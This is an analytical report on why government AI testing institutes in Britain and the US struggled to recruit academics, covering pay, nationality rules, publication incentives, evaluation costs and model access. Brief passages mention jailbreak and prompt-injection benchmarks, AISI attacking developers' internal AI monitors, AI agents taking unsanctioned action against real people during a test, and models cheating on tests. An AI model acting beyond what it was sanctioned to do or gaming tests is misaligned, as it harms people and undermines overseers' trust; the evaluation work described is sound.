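To test Hogarth's argument properly, the institute would need to compare its offers with candidates' existing salaries and record who accepted. If recruits from the safety community took larger pay cuts than other people with the same alternatives, the mission discount would be real. If academics turned down pay rises, the institute would have to look for a reason other than pay.

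### How far the citizenship rule shrinks the American pool

The December 2025 advert for the CAISI job required US citizenship. This excludes the large share of people building and testing models in American universities who are not citizens. The 2024 percentages below come from NCSES's *Research doctorate recipients, by detailed field of doctorate* and leave out people who did not report their citizenship.

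| Field of doctorate | Temporary visa holders | Citizens and permanent residents | Share on temporary visas |
|---|---|---|---|
| All computer and information sciences | 1,498 | 964 | 61% |
| Artificial intelligence | 190 | 97 | 66% |
| Data mining and machine learning | 155 | 58 | 73% |

In the two fields closest to AI testing, 345 of 500 graduates (69%) held temporary visas. The other 155 include permanent residents, who don't qualify but whom NCSES counts together with citizens. If one in ten of the 155 were a permanent resident, about 140 people could take the job, or 28% of the original 500. In a research group of ten doctoral students with this mix, about three could apply.

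Other sources give similar shares. In the Computing Research Association's *Doctoral Programs*, 64% of new computer science PhDs in 2025 whose residency was known were nonresidents. ITIF's *The United States Should Retain International Graduates to Meet Demand* (2025) cites a White House estimate that 59% of AI-relevant doctorates went to non-citizens in 2022. The rule therefore probably excludes between three-fifths and three-quarters of new PhDs.

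The citizenship rule removes a smaller share of senior academics, because many people who arrive as students later become citizens, and most at least have the chance. Marcelo Jauregui-Volpe reports in *New Data Show U.S. Retains Significant Share of Foreign Science and Engineering* that 32,650 of the 44,450 visa holders who earned science and engineering doctorates between 2017 and 2019 still lived in the United States in 2023. But naturalisation usually takes five years after permanent residence. The rule therefore does the most damage among doctoral students and recent graduates, who do much of the practical work of building benchmarks and would gain most from the centre's pay.

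The citizenship rule affects AI companies' staff too, since they come from the same doctoral programmes. Of the new US computing PhDs in 2025 whose first job was known, the Computing Research Association found that 62% went into industry, 32% into academia and 3% into government. Foreign graduates make up much of the industry and academic groups. The rule therefore helps to explain why the American centre struggles to hire anyone. It would explain a preference for the safety community only if that community had a much higher share of citizens than university groups do, and no published figures show this.

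### Nationality and vetting in Britain

Britain is more flexible about nationality. The AI Security Institute says it may be able to hire people of any nationality, and it encourages applications from those who do not meet the civil service's standard nationality rules. A foreign researcher at a British university could therefore apply for a job there even though the equivalent American job would be closed to them.

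Security vetting removes some of this flexibility. Every recruit needs a criminal record check and the civil service's basic clearance. The institute also has a "strong preference" for people who are eligible for a counter-terrorist check, and some jobs require higher clearance. The counter-terrorist check normally requires about three years' residence in Britain, which could count equally against a newly arrived postdoctoral researcher and an engineer who has just moved from San Francisco.

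### Direct hire, fixed terms and two-page résumés

The American centre does have one useful shortcut, direct-hire authority. Federal agencies normally have to score and rank applicants and give preference to military veterans, but under this authority they can skip both steps and choose anyone who meets the minimum requirements. NIST may use it in occupations where it has "a severe shortage of candidates", and has cited that shortage for research posts in the centre's Applied Systems team and a technical job in its Frontier Assessment team.

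Direct hire should make it easier to recruit academics, because a manager can pick a promising researcher without waiting for a formal competition to finish. It also makes hiring depend more on who the manager knows. A manager who knows people at safety non-profits but nobody in university language-processing groups could fill every post from the non-profits without breaking any rules.

The written requirements suit academics well. For the Applied Systems post, NIST asks for experience evaluating AI systems and a record of peer-reviewed publications. At the higher of the post's two grades, applicants must also have designed and led AI evaluation research. Someone who runs a university evaluation group closely fits this description, while a software engineer from an AI company might have no peer-reviewed papers. Elsewhere in the agency, NIST has advertised for a lead researcher with expertise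 in natural language processing to develop benchmarks.

The application process suits professors less well. NIST classes the Applied Systems job as "IT Specialist", a title that few professors would search for, and asks applicants to show competence in customer service. Education cannot count towards the requirements, although research done during a doctorate may count as experience. Reviewers read only the first two pages of a résumé. An academic CV often runs to ten pages or more and opens with degrees and prizes, so a professor who uploads it unchanged could fail to show any qualifying experience. One phone call from the hiring manager would prevent this.

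Job security is a more serious problem. NIST may extend the appointment for up to four years without a new competition. It may also impose a one-year trial period, after which the job ends unless the agency certifies in writing that keeping the person "advances the public interest". The centre has lost staff as well as directors, as ABC News reported in November 2026. A postdoctoral researcher, whose current contract may be shorter, would lose little by accepting. A tenured professor would be giving up a job for life for one that might end after a year, unless the university granted leave or the professor joined through NIST's associate programme, which lets people work there while remaining university employees.

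Federal ethics rules are harder on recruits from companies than on academics. Recruits must file a confidential financial disclosure within 30 days and again every year, and the law generally bars employees from working on matters in which they have a financial interest. Someone who owns shares in an AI company might have to sell them or stay away from tests of its models, and most academics would have fewer such shares.

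## Do publication and career incentives explain it?

Pressure to publish partly explains why governments hired so few academics, which low pay could not explain. The pressure affects academics much more than people from companies and non-profits. Universities give credit for inventing a test but little for keeping it working, and someone who does classified work may have nothing to show a future university employer. But the British institute lets its staff publish, and most of the American secrecy dates from June 2026, two years after the first hires.

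### How university work differs from testing

Academics in machine learning advance mainly by publishing papers at a few large conferences with fixed deadlines. Reviewers look for something new. The first author, often a doctoral student or postdoctoral researcher, gets most of the credit. In the United States, a new assistant professor typically has about six years to earn tenure, a permanent post, and usually has to leave if the university refuses it. Britain has no such deadline, but lecturers still need papers to be promoted. In both countries, the grants that pay for students and postdocs last a few years, and applicants for the next grant have to show what they published with the last one.

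A testing institute has to run the same tests on one model after another and repeat the runs often enough to tell real differences from chance. It also has to repair old tests when the surrounding software changes. This work produces little that a conference reviewer would consider new.

Conference publication can also be too slow for this kind of testing, since review alone often takes three months. The Chinese company Z.ai released its GLM-5.2 model on 16 June 2026. CAISI (2026) finished assessing it 22 days later, on 8 July, and published its main findings on 17 July.

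Large teams make first authorship scarce. The institute's AgentHarm benchmark had fourteen authors. If a team of ten published two papers a year and took turns, each person would be first author once every five years.

The preference for novelty extends beyond AI. *From Papers to Progress* (2026), a paper about software engineering research, reports that replication studies are harder to get past reviewers and that work on shared infrastructure may not count towards promotion. One participant complained that "too much effort goes into chasing 'new' rather than consolidating our knowledge". This evidence comes from a neighbouring field and partly reflects researchers' own views of how that field treats them.

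### Credit for building tests and for maintaining them

The most direct evidence on AI suggests that building a benchmark is a good career move. *Benchmark of Benchmarks* (Chu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 benchmark papers on language model safety with 382 other papers on the same topics. The benchmarks covered jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards), prompt injection (hidden instructions that hijack a model) and hallucination (false statements that a model makes up). All the papers appeared between November 2022 and November 2024.

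Benchmark papers attracted citations about as fast as other papers. In a random pair of one benchmark paper and one other paper, the benchmark paper would have the higher citation rate about 56% of the time, which is too close to 50% to count as a real difference. The benchmark papers' code was more popular on GitHub, where most researchers share their code.

Maintenance brought less reward. Benchmark authors maintained their code more actively than other authors. A randomly chosen benchmark repository would have more recorded changes than a randomly chosen non-benchmark repository about 69% of the time. But Chu and colleagues found no significant link between how actively authors maintained a benchmark and how often other researchers cited it. With only 27 benchmark repositories, they could have missed a modest effect.

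The fame of a benchmark's authors mattered much more. A benchmark's citation rate had a correlation of 0.71, where 1 is a perfect correlation, with its most prominent author's h-index, a measure of how often other researchers cite that author's papers. This doesn't prove that fame brings citations, because famous researchers may also do better work. Still, a doctoral student who wants citations would probably do better to find a well-known co-author than to spend a year on repairs.

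Many of the benchmarks needed those repairs. Two doctoral researchers tried to run each one, with a limit of four hours for setup and debugging. Twelve of the 31 ran as published. About nine more ran after fixes, often to mismatched software versions or nonexistent file paths. The rest had no code to run or did not work. An institute that adopted one of these benchmarks would often have to finish the engineering itself.

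An older study found similar weaknesses. In *BetterBench*, Reuel, Hardy and colleagues (2024) scored 24 AI benchmarks against 46 criteria, giving 0 to 15 points for each criterion. The average for maintenance was 9.6, just below the 10 they considered reasonably good. Some maintenance criteria were modest, such as having a working feedback channel, so the score is weak evidence of whether developers kept repairing their benchmarks for years.

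The results on repeated runs matter more to a testing institute. Fourteen of the 24 benchmarks had neither repeated runs of the same model nor any measure of statistical uncertainty, and 17 had no easy script for reproducing the original results. Berkeley's MMLU scored lowest overall. Reuel and colleagues assume that benchmark developers don't know what good practice looks like. If that is right, a checklist would help more than a change in how universities promote people.

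Checklists would not solve the problem of staff turnover. According to *Autonomous Driving Research Requires a Community-Driven Data Paradigm* (2026), datasets for self-driving cars are poorly maintained because "students graduate, researchers move on, and grants end". The same is true of most university groups that build AI benchmarks. An institute could therefore have academics design a test and its own engineers maintain it.

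### What secrecy prevents

An academic who joins a testing institute may be unable to publish because a developer's access terms forbid it, the work is classified, or a superior orders them not to.

President Trump's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), called for a voluntary framework under which developers give the government early access to their most capable models. The government can have access for up to 30 days before the developer shares the model with other trusted partners, under nondisclosure requirements. The order does not specify how long these requirements last. An academic would lose little if the requirements ended when the model was released, because papers take months to publish anyway, but could not publish the results if the requirements covered them permanently.

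The White House finalised the framework in August 2026, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that it had not released the text. The Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit, sued for information about it. According to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, the administration declined to hand over key documents. An academic considering a job that involves these models therefore can't look up what the framework would let them publish.

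The same order gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA 60 days to create a classified process for measuring the cyber abilities of AI models. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". NIST has only a consulting role, through the Commerce Department. The agencies may share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

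Classified work is the worst case for an academic career, because researchers usually cannot publish its tasks, methods or scores, and nobody outside can check or cite them. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA both sets the standard and applies it without outside validation. Liu proposes outside laboratories as assessors. But the order's classified process covers only cyber abilities, so it is no reason to classify a test of persuasion or a study of how well models answer chemistry questions.

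In June 2026, Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relayed a Wall Street Journal report, based on unnamed sources, that officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government implemented the order. *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026) contains the Republican senator's letter asking the White House to let the centre publish where possible. Budd argued that open findings help other researchers and benchmark developers.

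NIST lists several of the centre's publications from after June, including guidance for developers and the GLM-5.2 assessment. The centre also worked with its British counterpart on the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which covers another Chinese model. ABC News was therefore too broad when it reported, by November, that the centre had stopped publishing its research altogether.

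The halt seems to have affected some subjects more than others. In a letter to the Commerce Secretary, Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, complained that the centre no longer published results on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, although it was supposed to do so, as appropriate, under the administration's own AI Action Plan. The main findings on GLM-5.2 fit this complaint, since they cover the model's abilities, safeguards and security but not censorship. Published results on unreleased models seem to have stopped much earlier. The only pre-release test on NIST's list dates from when the centre was the US AI Safety Institute.

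These American restrictions cannot explain who joined in early 2024, because the order did not exist yet. They could make academics harder to recruit now.

### Who can still publish what

The British institute, AISI, still publishes a wide range of work. In *Import AI 465*, Clark (2026) describes its first public analysis of how far openly available models trail the leading closed ones in cyber ability. AISI's website also has a report on an incident in which AI agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during one of the institute's tests.

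The website also offers optstop, a software tool that keeps repeating a test where the results are uncertain and stops once they are precise enough. Repeated runs, which may look like routine work, led in this case to a new method that the institute could publish.

The American centre can still publish methods and guidance, including some work with an intelligence agency. In October 2026 it released NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which anyone may share without restriction. The draft guidance on uplift studies, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), followed in November.

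| Type of work | British institute | American centre |
|---|---|---|
| Methods and guidance | Yes | Yes |
| Tests of publicly available models | Yes | Yes for Chinese models' abilities and safeguards; reportedly no for propaganda and censorship |
| Tests of unreleased models | Some, with sensitive results withheld | One joint test on NIST's list, from its time as the US AI Safety Institute |
| Cyber assessments under the June 2026 order | Not covered by the order | Classified; agencies may share them "as appropriate" |

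Job adverts also suggest that academics who join an institute can keep publishing. An AISI advert for research scientists lists publishing "technical reports and academic papers" among the duties, and accepts peer-reviewed papers as evidence of research excellence. The American centre's advert for its Applied Systems team requires a record of peer-reviewed work and includes writing research publications among the duties.

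Staff do publish, as AgentHarm and the institute's persuasion study in *Science* show. But it isn't clear from the adverts how much time staff have for papers once the urgent tests are done. A technical report may satisfy the institute but count for little with a university promotion committee.

### Which academics have most to lose

A year without publications hurts researchers more the sooner their record will be judged. A postdoc on a two-year contract would lose half the time they have to build a record for a permanent job. An assistant professor with six years to earn tenure would lose a sixth of that time, unless the university paused the tenure clock.

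A doctoral student who spent a year on testing would lose a fifth of a five-year programme, but many students do not want an academic career. Most new computing PhDs in the United States go into industry, where a year of testing unreleased models could help them more than another paper. Tenured professors risk the least because they keep their jobs, but their students may lose a supervisor and a well-known co-author.

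The obstacle is therefore probably greatest for postdocs who want to become professors and for assistant professors without tenure. They are also among the academics who find government pay most attractive, so their career incentives conflict with their financial ones.

The British taskforce's first professors loosely fit this pattern. Gal, who was more senior, kept his Oxford post. Krueger, still an assistant professor, was returning to academia within five months. But he was only a consultant, and his departure could have had other causes.

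### Recognising the obstacle and reducing it

An official could start by asking people who decline an offer what would have changed their minds. If a postdoc turns down a pay rise but accepts once the institute guarantees a publishable project, publication was probably the obstacle. If the guarantee makes no difference, the official should look for another reason, such as location or dislike of the institute's mission.

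Short stays are harder to interpret. They would point to career pressure if the people leaving were mostly postdocs and untenured academics, especially if they left just before they had to apply for university jobs or face a tenure review. But someone who returns to a university after two years with several papers may have done exactly what the institute wanted.

A comparison within one institute would be more informative. Suppose one team does mostly secret work, another publishes freely, and both offer the same pay. If academics accept fewer offers from the first team and leave it sooner, secrecy is a likely cause. The official would still have to allow for differences in the teams' subjects and security vetting.

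The British institute has tried to reduce this obstacle by giving academics work they can publish. AISI's *Academic Engagement*, written before the institute changed its name in 2025, invites them to join projects usually lasting four to six months. The institute promises to make the results public, for instance through joint conference papers or open-source code. Its examples include a project with Sergey Levine at Berkeley on reducing deception in AI models and one with Zico Kolter at Carnegie Mellon on making models forget dangerous knowledge. These are the kind of new research problems that universities reward, so the scheme does little to get old tests maintained or rerun.

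Academics have also tried to raise the status of benchmarks. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, created a separate track for datasets and benchmarks in 2021, which gave researchers a prestigious place to publish them. *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (2024) argues that the sites hosting datasets could do more to present them as valuable scholarly work.

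Neither step provides money to maintain a benchmark after publication. *On the missing benchmarks layer and a potential solution* (2026) proposes a shared regional collection of benchmarks that would credit universities by name for their contributions, but leaves open who would maintain the tests and who would pay to run them.

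## Do limited compute and model access explain it?

A lack of computing power and model access does little to explain why academics turned down government testing jobs, because the jobs provided both. It better explains why the institutes seldom used university groups as outside partners. A group that stays at its university has to pay for its own tests, and it can test an unreleased model only if the developer agrees.

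Testing a model takes much less processing power than training one, but people who say that academics lack "compute" often don't distinguish between the two. Even with enough compute for both, academics would still need permission to test a model before its release.

### Compute to train models

The figures still used for academic compute come from *$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024), which surveyed 50 academic AI researchers at 35 institutions in April 2024. A typical respondent could use four GPUs, the processors that train and run AI models, for days at a time. About 85% had no budget to rent cloud computers, and one reported waiting up to three days for a turn on the university's machines. About 60% of respondents were doctoral students, and the survey spread by word of mouth, Twitter and Slack, so it may understate what a professor with large grants could use.

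Four GPUs are far too few to train anything close to a commercial model. Khandelwal and colleagues estimated that four high-end GPUs would need 18 days to train Pythia-1B, a language model that was already small and old. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) reports that industry produced nearly 90% of notable AI models in 2024, and the research group Epoch AI identified none from academia.

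But most tests involve no training. A closed model runs on its developer's computers, and the tester pays for each token, a chunk of text roughly three-quarters of a word long. The tester's own hardware matters mainly for open models, which anyone can download and run, and for tests that retrain a model, for instance to see whether an attacker could remove its safeguards. Four high-end GPUs can run a mid-sized open model but not the largest ones.

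National schemes have since given some academics more access to computing and models. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) reports that the pilot of the US National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) connected about 900 research teams and educators with computing, data and AI models in its first two and a half years. In September 2026 the National Science Foundation (NSF) awarded $35 million over five years, or $7 million a year, for a centre to run the permanent version. NSF describes the centre's work as coordination, a national portal, support and training, so the award will not buy many processors.

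Access to shared machines is also uneven. Allen and Taufer found that researchers at R1 universities, the most research-intensive ones, used roughly three-quarters of the computing time on national resources between 2014 and 2023. This matters less for AI testing than for computing research overall, because the best-known benchmark builders, such as those at Berkeley, Stanford and Princeton, work at R1 universities. It is unclear whether the typical academic now has more than four GPUs, since Allen and Taufer still relied on the 2024 survey when they wrote in November 2026.

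In 2023, UKRI's *£300 million to launch first phase of new AI Research Resource* promised Britain's newly formed government testing team, the Frontier AI Taskforce, priority access to the new national computing facility. The facility's largest machine, Isambard-AI at the University of Bristol, has 5,444 GPUs, and the UK government (2025) has committed £1 billion to expanding public computing capacity twenty-fold in five years. AISI now advertises priority access to more than £1.5 billion of compute, a figure that covers machines it shares with others rather than its own computing budget.

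University researchers can apply for time on the same machines, but so can companies. Sovereign AI's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026) reports that start-ups asked for more than 67 million GPU-hours in three months. Isambard-AI would take about 17 months to supply that many, even with every GPU running nonstop.

The British institute therefore has an advantage over universities in work on open models. The supercomputers help much less with closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, which run on the companies' own machines. Both the institute and a university need money for fees to use those models.

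### What it costs to run tests

Some universities did test models, which is the clearest evidence that they could afford to. In 2022, Stanford's HELM project spent roughly $100,000 on fees and computing time to run 30 models through its question sets, according to Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026). Each model that required a fee cost between $85 and $10,926 to test.

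Agent tests cost more per task because the model may take dozens of steps, and each step uses tokens. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest public example, the Princeton-led HAL project. The team ran 21,730 attempts at tasks with nine models on nine benchmarks for about $40,000 in fees, or $1.84 an attempt. Setting up a single benchmark could also take someone a week, until the team wrote software that cut this to hours.

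*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) used HAL's records to estimate a median cost of about $800 for testing one agent on a full set of benchmarks. The text mentions eight benchmarks, but the cost table lists seven, with medians that add up to $790. With the most expensive run on each of the seven, the total would be about $7,600.

Suppose a university group wants to test four models on these seven benchmarks, with five attempts at each task to separate ability from luck. Together the benchmarks contain 982 tasks, so the group would need 19,640 attempts, almost as many as HAL ran in total. The last two rows of the table show what could happen if the group also let the models use far more tokens.

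| Test round | At median costs | At the highest recorded costs |
|---|---|---|
| One model, one attempt at each task | $800 | $7,600 |
| Four models, one attempt | $3,200 | $30,500 |
| Four models, five attempts | $16,000 | $153,000 |
| Four models, five attempts, half of them costing ten times as much | $88,000 | $839,000 |
| Four models, five attempts, all of them costing ten times as much | $160,000 | $1.5 million |

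The round in the third row would cost about $36,000 at HAL's average of $1.84 an attempt. This is higher than the median estimate because a few very expensive runs raise the average.

In October 2024, AISI offered grants of up to £200,000, or $260,000 at $1.30 to the pound, for research on making society more resilient to AI. The $16,000 round would take 6% of the largest grant and cost much less than employing a postdoctoral researcher for a year. The $160,000 round would take 62%, leaving little to pay the people who design the tests and study the results. At the highest recorded costs, the round with ordinary token limits would take more than half the grant, and the round with tenfold costs would take almost six grants.

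A grant would also have to cover more than one round of testing, because new models come out every few months. A group that tested one new model a month on the same benchmarks, with five attempts at each task, would spend $48,000 a year at median costs, or $480,000 if costs were ten times higher.

Five attempts may not be enough to test reliability. Hugging Face cites a customer-service benchmark on which an agent scored 60% on a single run but 25% when it had to succeed on all eight runs. Running all of HAL's tests eight times would cost about $320,000.

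These costs would matter to the American centre too. One $160,000 round would use 1.6% of its $10 million appropriation, and a $1.5 million round would use 15%.

### Why higher token limits matter

An evaluator has to decide how many tokens a model may use before the test stops. A low limit saves money but can make a capable model look weak, because the test may stop before the model has finished the task.

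AISI's *More compute, more capability* measured this effect in the British institute's tests of hacking skills. It estimated the longest tasks the best models could complete with an 80% chance of success, measured by the time a skilled human would need. The estimate rose from roughly two hours with a limit of 2.5 million tokens to 14 hours with a limit of 50 million. No model completed the institute's 32-step simulated network attack with fewer than 30 million tokens. A university group that could afford only 2.5 million tokens would have seriously underestimated the danger.

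Each further gain of the same size takes more tokens. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, success rates rose by about the same number of percentage points each time the token limit doubled. In the institute's example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million. That 25-point gain would require 25 times as many tokens. If the pattern continued, the next 25 points would require 25 times as many again, or 1.25 billion tokens an attempt.

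Even so, the institute's costs in March 2026 were fairly modest. With a limit of 50 million tokens, an attempt cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. At that average, five attempts at each of 71 hacking tasks, the number in the institute's main set, would cost $3,550 per model, which many university groups could afford.

The hardest tasks now cost much more. AISI's *Optimal stopping* reports that some tests need hundreds of millions of tokens. If an attempt that used all 50 million tokens cost $60, the price was $1.20 per million, and an attempt that used 300 million would cost $360. Five attempts at each of ten such tasks would cost $18,000 per model, about five times the cost of the whole 71-task set.

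Raising the limit is not always worth the money. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks at higher limits and compared the results with those at the limits evaluators normally use. The table shows the average gain on the five benchmarks outside cybersecurity.

| Benchmark | Usual limit (tokens) | Higher limit (tokens) | Gain in percentage points |
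|---|---|---|---|
| Expert questions (Humanity's Last Exam) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| Advanced mathematics (FrontierMath) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Command-line tasks (TerminalBench) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| Software repairs (SWE-Bench Pro) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| Medical conversations (HealthBench) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 (benchmark's own points) |

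The gains in mathematics and on the expert questions varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath figure is based on only 12 problems. The medical result does suggest that a university group could test health advice at the usual limit and lose almost nothing, but the group could not measure hacking that way.

The study shows how much an institute can spend on a question of method. The part outside cybersecurity involved 23,880 attempts, slightly more than HAL. McFadyen and colleagues don't report the cost, but if each attempt had cost $10, the average for the institute's hacking tests, the total would have been about $240,000, nearly all of a £200,000 grant.

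### Whether testing is getting cheaper

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell by a factor of about 5 to 10 a year between April 2024 and November 2025. But over the same period, the cost of running the best model rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, because the best models became larger and wrote out much longer reasoning.

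A group that keeps checking for the same ability will therefore pay less each year, while a group that always tests the newest model may pay more, though not on every test. *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) lists June 2026 costs of $715 to $935 for running each of three leading models through 500 software repairs, or $1.43 to $1.87 per repair. HAL's median for similar tasks was $3.26. The comparison is imperfect because the two projects used different software around the models, but it doesn't suggest that every agent test is becoming unaffordable.

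Researchers have also found ways to run fewer or shorter tests. Ndzomga proposes keeping only the tasks that earlier agents passed 30% to 70% of the time, which cuts the number of tasks by 44% to 70%. The remaining tasks still rank agents in almost the same order, but they are much worse at predicting an agent's actual score. A ranking is enough for a public leaderboard, but a government institute usually needs to know whether a model can do something dangerous at all.

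Shi and colleagues instead stop an attempt once software can predict how it will end. This saved 13% to 26% of the steps, and the predictions were right 89% to 97% of the time. But the software learns from many earlier attempts at the same benchmark, which a new government test would not have.

The British institute's tool, optstop, needs no such history. In trials on public benchmarks, such as mathematics and science questions, it saved 57% to 97% of planned runs. The saving may be smaller for agent tests, where evaluators often plan only a few attempts because each is expensive. The tool is free, so a university group can use it.

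### Permission to test unreleased models

A university cannot buy early access to a model. It can pay to use the model once the developer puts it on sale, on the same terms as any other customer. The institutes can start before then, and they see more than customers do.

The British and American institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before their releases in late 2024. The British institute later tested a pre-release snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5. In 2026 Anthropic gave the institute two versions of Mythos Preview. McFadyen and colleagues report that the newer one was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated network attacks.

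Institutes can also test versions with some or all of the safeguards switched off. Anthropic said in September 2025 that it had given the British and American testers models ranging from completely unprotected to fully protected. A public model will usually refuse to help with a weapon, and a tester who sees only the refusal can't tell whether the model could help an attacker who got past the safeguards.

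Developers also give the institutes technical help. AISI says its work with companies gives it privileged access to how they develop models. In July 2026 it described attacking the internal monitors that companies use to watch their own AI systems for bad behaviour. A university group would not normally know enough about those monitors to design such a test.

Some academics have had early access as individuals. OpenAI asked more than 50 outside experts, including academics, to probe GPT-4 before its release in March 2023. But they were working for OpenAI on its terms, unlike a university group that chooses its own tests and publishes the results.

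### Proposals for wider access, and developers' objections

Even testing a public model can be risky for an academic. Developers' terms of use often forbid attempts to get past safeguards, and a researcher who tries could lose their account or face a legal threat. In March 2024 a group led by Shayne Longpre at MIT proposed a "safe harbour" to prevent this. Developers would promise not to sue researchers, or suspend their accounts, if they tested models in good faith and reported flaws responsibly. Developers could let universities or other trusted bodies decide who qualified.

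A safe harbour would protect academics but would not give them more access to models. Benjamin Bucknall and Robert Trager, who work on AI governance, proposed in 2023 that developers offer special research access. Vetted researchers could retrain a model or inspect more of its internal outputs through a controlled connection, without holding a copy of it. This would help with some of the tests that ordinary customers cannot run, but it would help with pre-deployment tests only if developers opened the connection before release.

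Developers have two serious objections, the first of which is security. Someone could pose as a researcher to get an unprotected model, and every extra site with access gives thieves another target. Tests can also go wrong without malice, as when the British institute's AI agents acted against real people and organisations in 2026. The institute has since changed its security, but said in October that it had more to do. If a specialist government body can lose control of a test, a developer has good reason to hesitate before giving a university department the same model.

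This objection is strong for tests of hacking agents but much weaker for a study of persuasion or a set of chemistry questions. A model that can only answer questions through a controlled connection can't attack anyone's computers. Developers could therefore give universities early access for some kinds of test but not others.

The other objection is that testing an unreleased model can reveal its abilities and launch date to competitors, and doctoral students often go on to work for those competitors. Nondisclosure agreements would reduce this risk but also restrict what the academics could publish. Confidentiality can also be an excuse. A developer that chooses its own testers can avoid the ones most likely to embarrass it, which is a reason for someone else to vet the testers.

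### Which shortage mattered most

In 2023 the most important shortage was permission to test models before their release. Training compute was mostly irrelevant to testing, and a well-funded university group could afford question sets. The few organisations with early access gained experience that others could not get. Christiano's ARC Evals examined GPT-4 before its release. Within months ARC Evals was a partner of the British taskforce, and in 2024 the American institute hired Christiano.

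But permission to test unreleased models can't explain why the taskforce's first contracts went to companies. The taskforce started testing those models only after October 2023, when Trail of Bits and Faculty had finished or nearly finished their work for it. Before then, a university group could have built tests on models that anyone could pay to use.

Lack of permission is still the most important constraint on pre-deployment tests, and it now limits testing of some models after their announcement too. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 but gave it only to selected organisations, so most university groups could not have tested it even with more money. For models that are on sale, the main obstacle is now the cost of long agent tests. A larger grant can solve that problem, and the British institute's newer Alignment Project offers up to £5 million in cloud credits alongside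 its grants.

University groups can help officials test unreleased models without having access to them. A group can build a test and try it on public models, and an institute can then run it on the unreleased one. Both can use the same tools, because the British institute has offered its testing software, Inspect, free to anyone since April 2024. The developer would have to trust only the institute. But the academics might never see the full results, and they would have to rely on the institute's staff to notice if the new model found a way to cheat on the test.

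## Does lack of experience with AI agents explain it?

Lack of experience with AI agents was an obstacle for universities in early 2023, but it explains little after that. University groups published several tests for AI agents that summer, while the British taskforce was still recruiting. By late 2024 the American institute was running two tests from Stanford on an unreleased model. Most university groups still lacked practice in running such tests, especially in getting the best performance from an unfamiliar model within a few weeks.

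### How an agent test works

The joint British and American test of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in October 2024, is a good example because the institutes, then called UK AISI and US AISI, published their methods in detail. They published the main results that November in *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*. Their longer technical report explains how they ran the tests.

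Testers start by choosing tasks that are hard enough to be informative but easy to mark. To test hacking skills, both institutes used capture-the-flag challenges, in which the agent has to find a secret piece of text hidden in a practice computer system. Software can mark these by checking whether the agent submitted the right text. The American institute used Cybench, a set of 40 challenges from competitions for human hackers. The fastest human teams took between two minutes and almost 25 hours to solve each one. The British institute used 47 challenges, 15 from a public competition and 32 written privately by its own staff and outside experts.

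The institutes also tested whether the model could do software and AI development. The American one used nine of the 13 tasks in MLAgentBench, which mostly give the agent a small machine-learning program to make faster or more accurate. It dropped the other four because agents would have spent too much of their time on setup. The British institute used 14 groups of tasks, which took human experts between five minutes and 20 hours each.

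The tester then has to set up an environment for the agent. Both institutes used containers, software compartments that behave like separate computers, and installed the tools a human would use. A container keeps an agent away from the tester's own files but doesn't necessarily cut it off from the internet. In the American machine-learning tasks, for example, agents could go online to install software.

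A model only produces text, so testers also build a scaffold, the software that turns this text into actions. The institutes used a simple loop called ReAct. The scaffold sends the model the task, a list of tools and a record of the steps so far. The model writes some reasoning and proposes a command. The scaffold runs the command in the container, adds the result to the record and sends everything back to the model. The loop repeats until the agent finishes or reaches a limit.

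The limit on Cybench was 100 messages per attempt, with ten attempts at each task. Halving the message limit would have lowered Claude's success rate by less than 1%, so 100 messages were probably enough for that model with that scaffold.

The number of attempts affects the score more. Pass@1 is the average success rate for a single attempt, while Pass@10 is the share of tasks the agent solves at least once in ten attempts. If an agent has a chance *p* of solving a task on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success in ten is 1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰, so a 20% chance on one attempt becomes 89% over ten. Pass@10 is more relevant when an attacker can easily see whether an attempt has worked and try again.

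| Test | Tasks | Attempts per task | Upgraded Claude | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench (American) | 40 | 10 | 32.5% (Pass@10) | 35% |
| Hacking, non-expert level (British) | 29 | 10 | 90% (Pass@10) | 82% |
| Hacking, apprentice level (British) | 14 | 10 | 36% (Pass@10) | 29% |
| MLAgentBench (American) | 9 | 5 | 57% (average score) | 48% |

The MLAgentBench score runs from 0% for a basic starting solution to 100% for the best human result.

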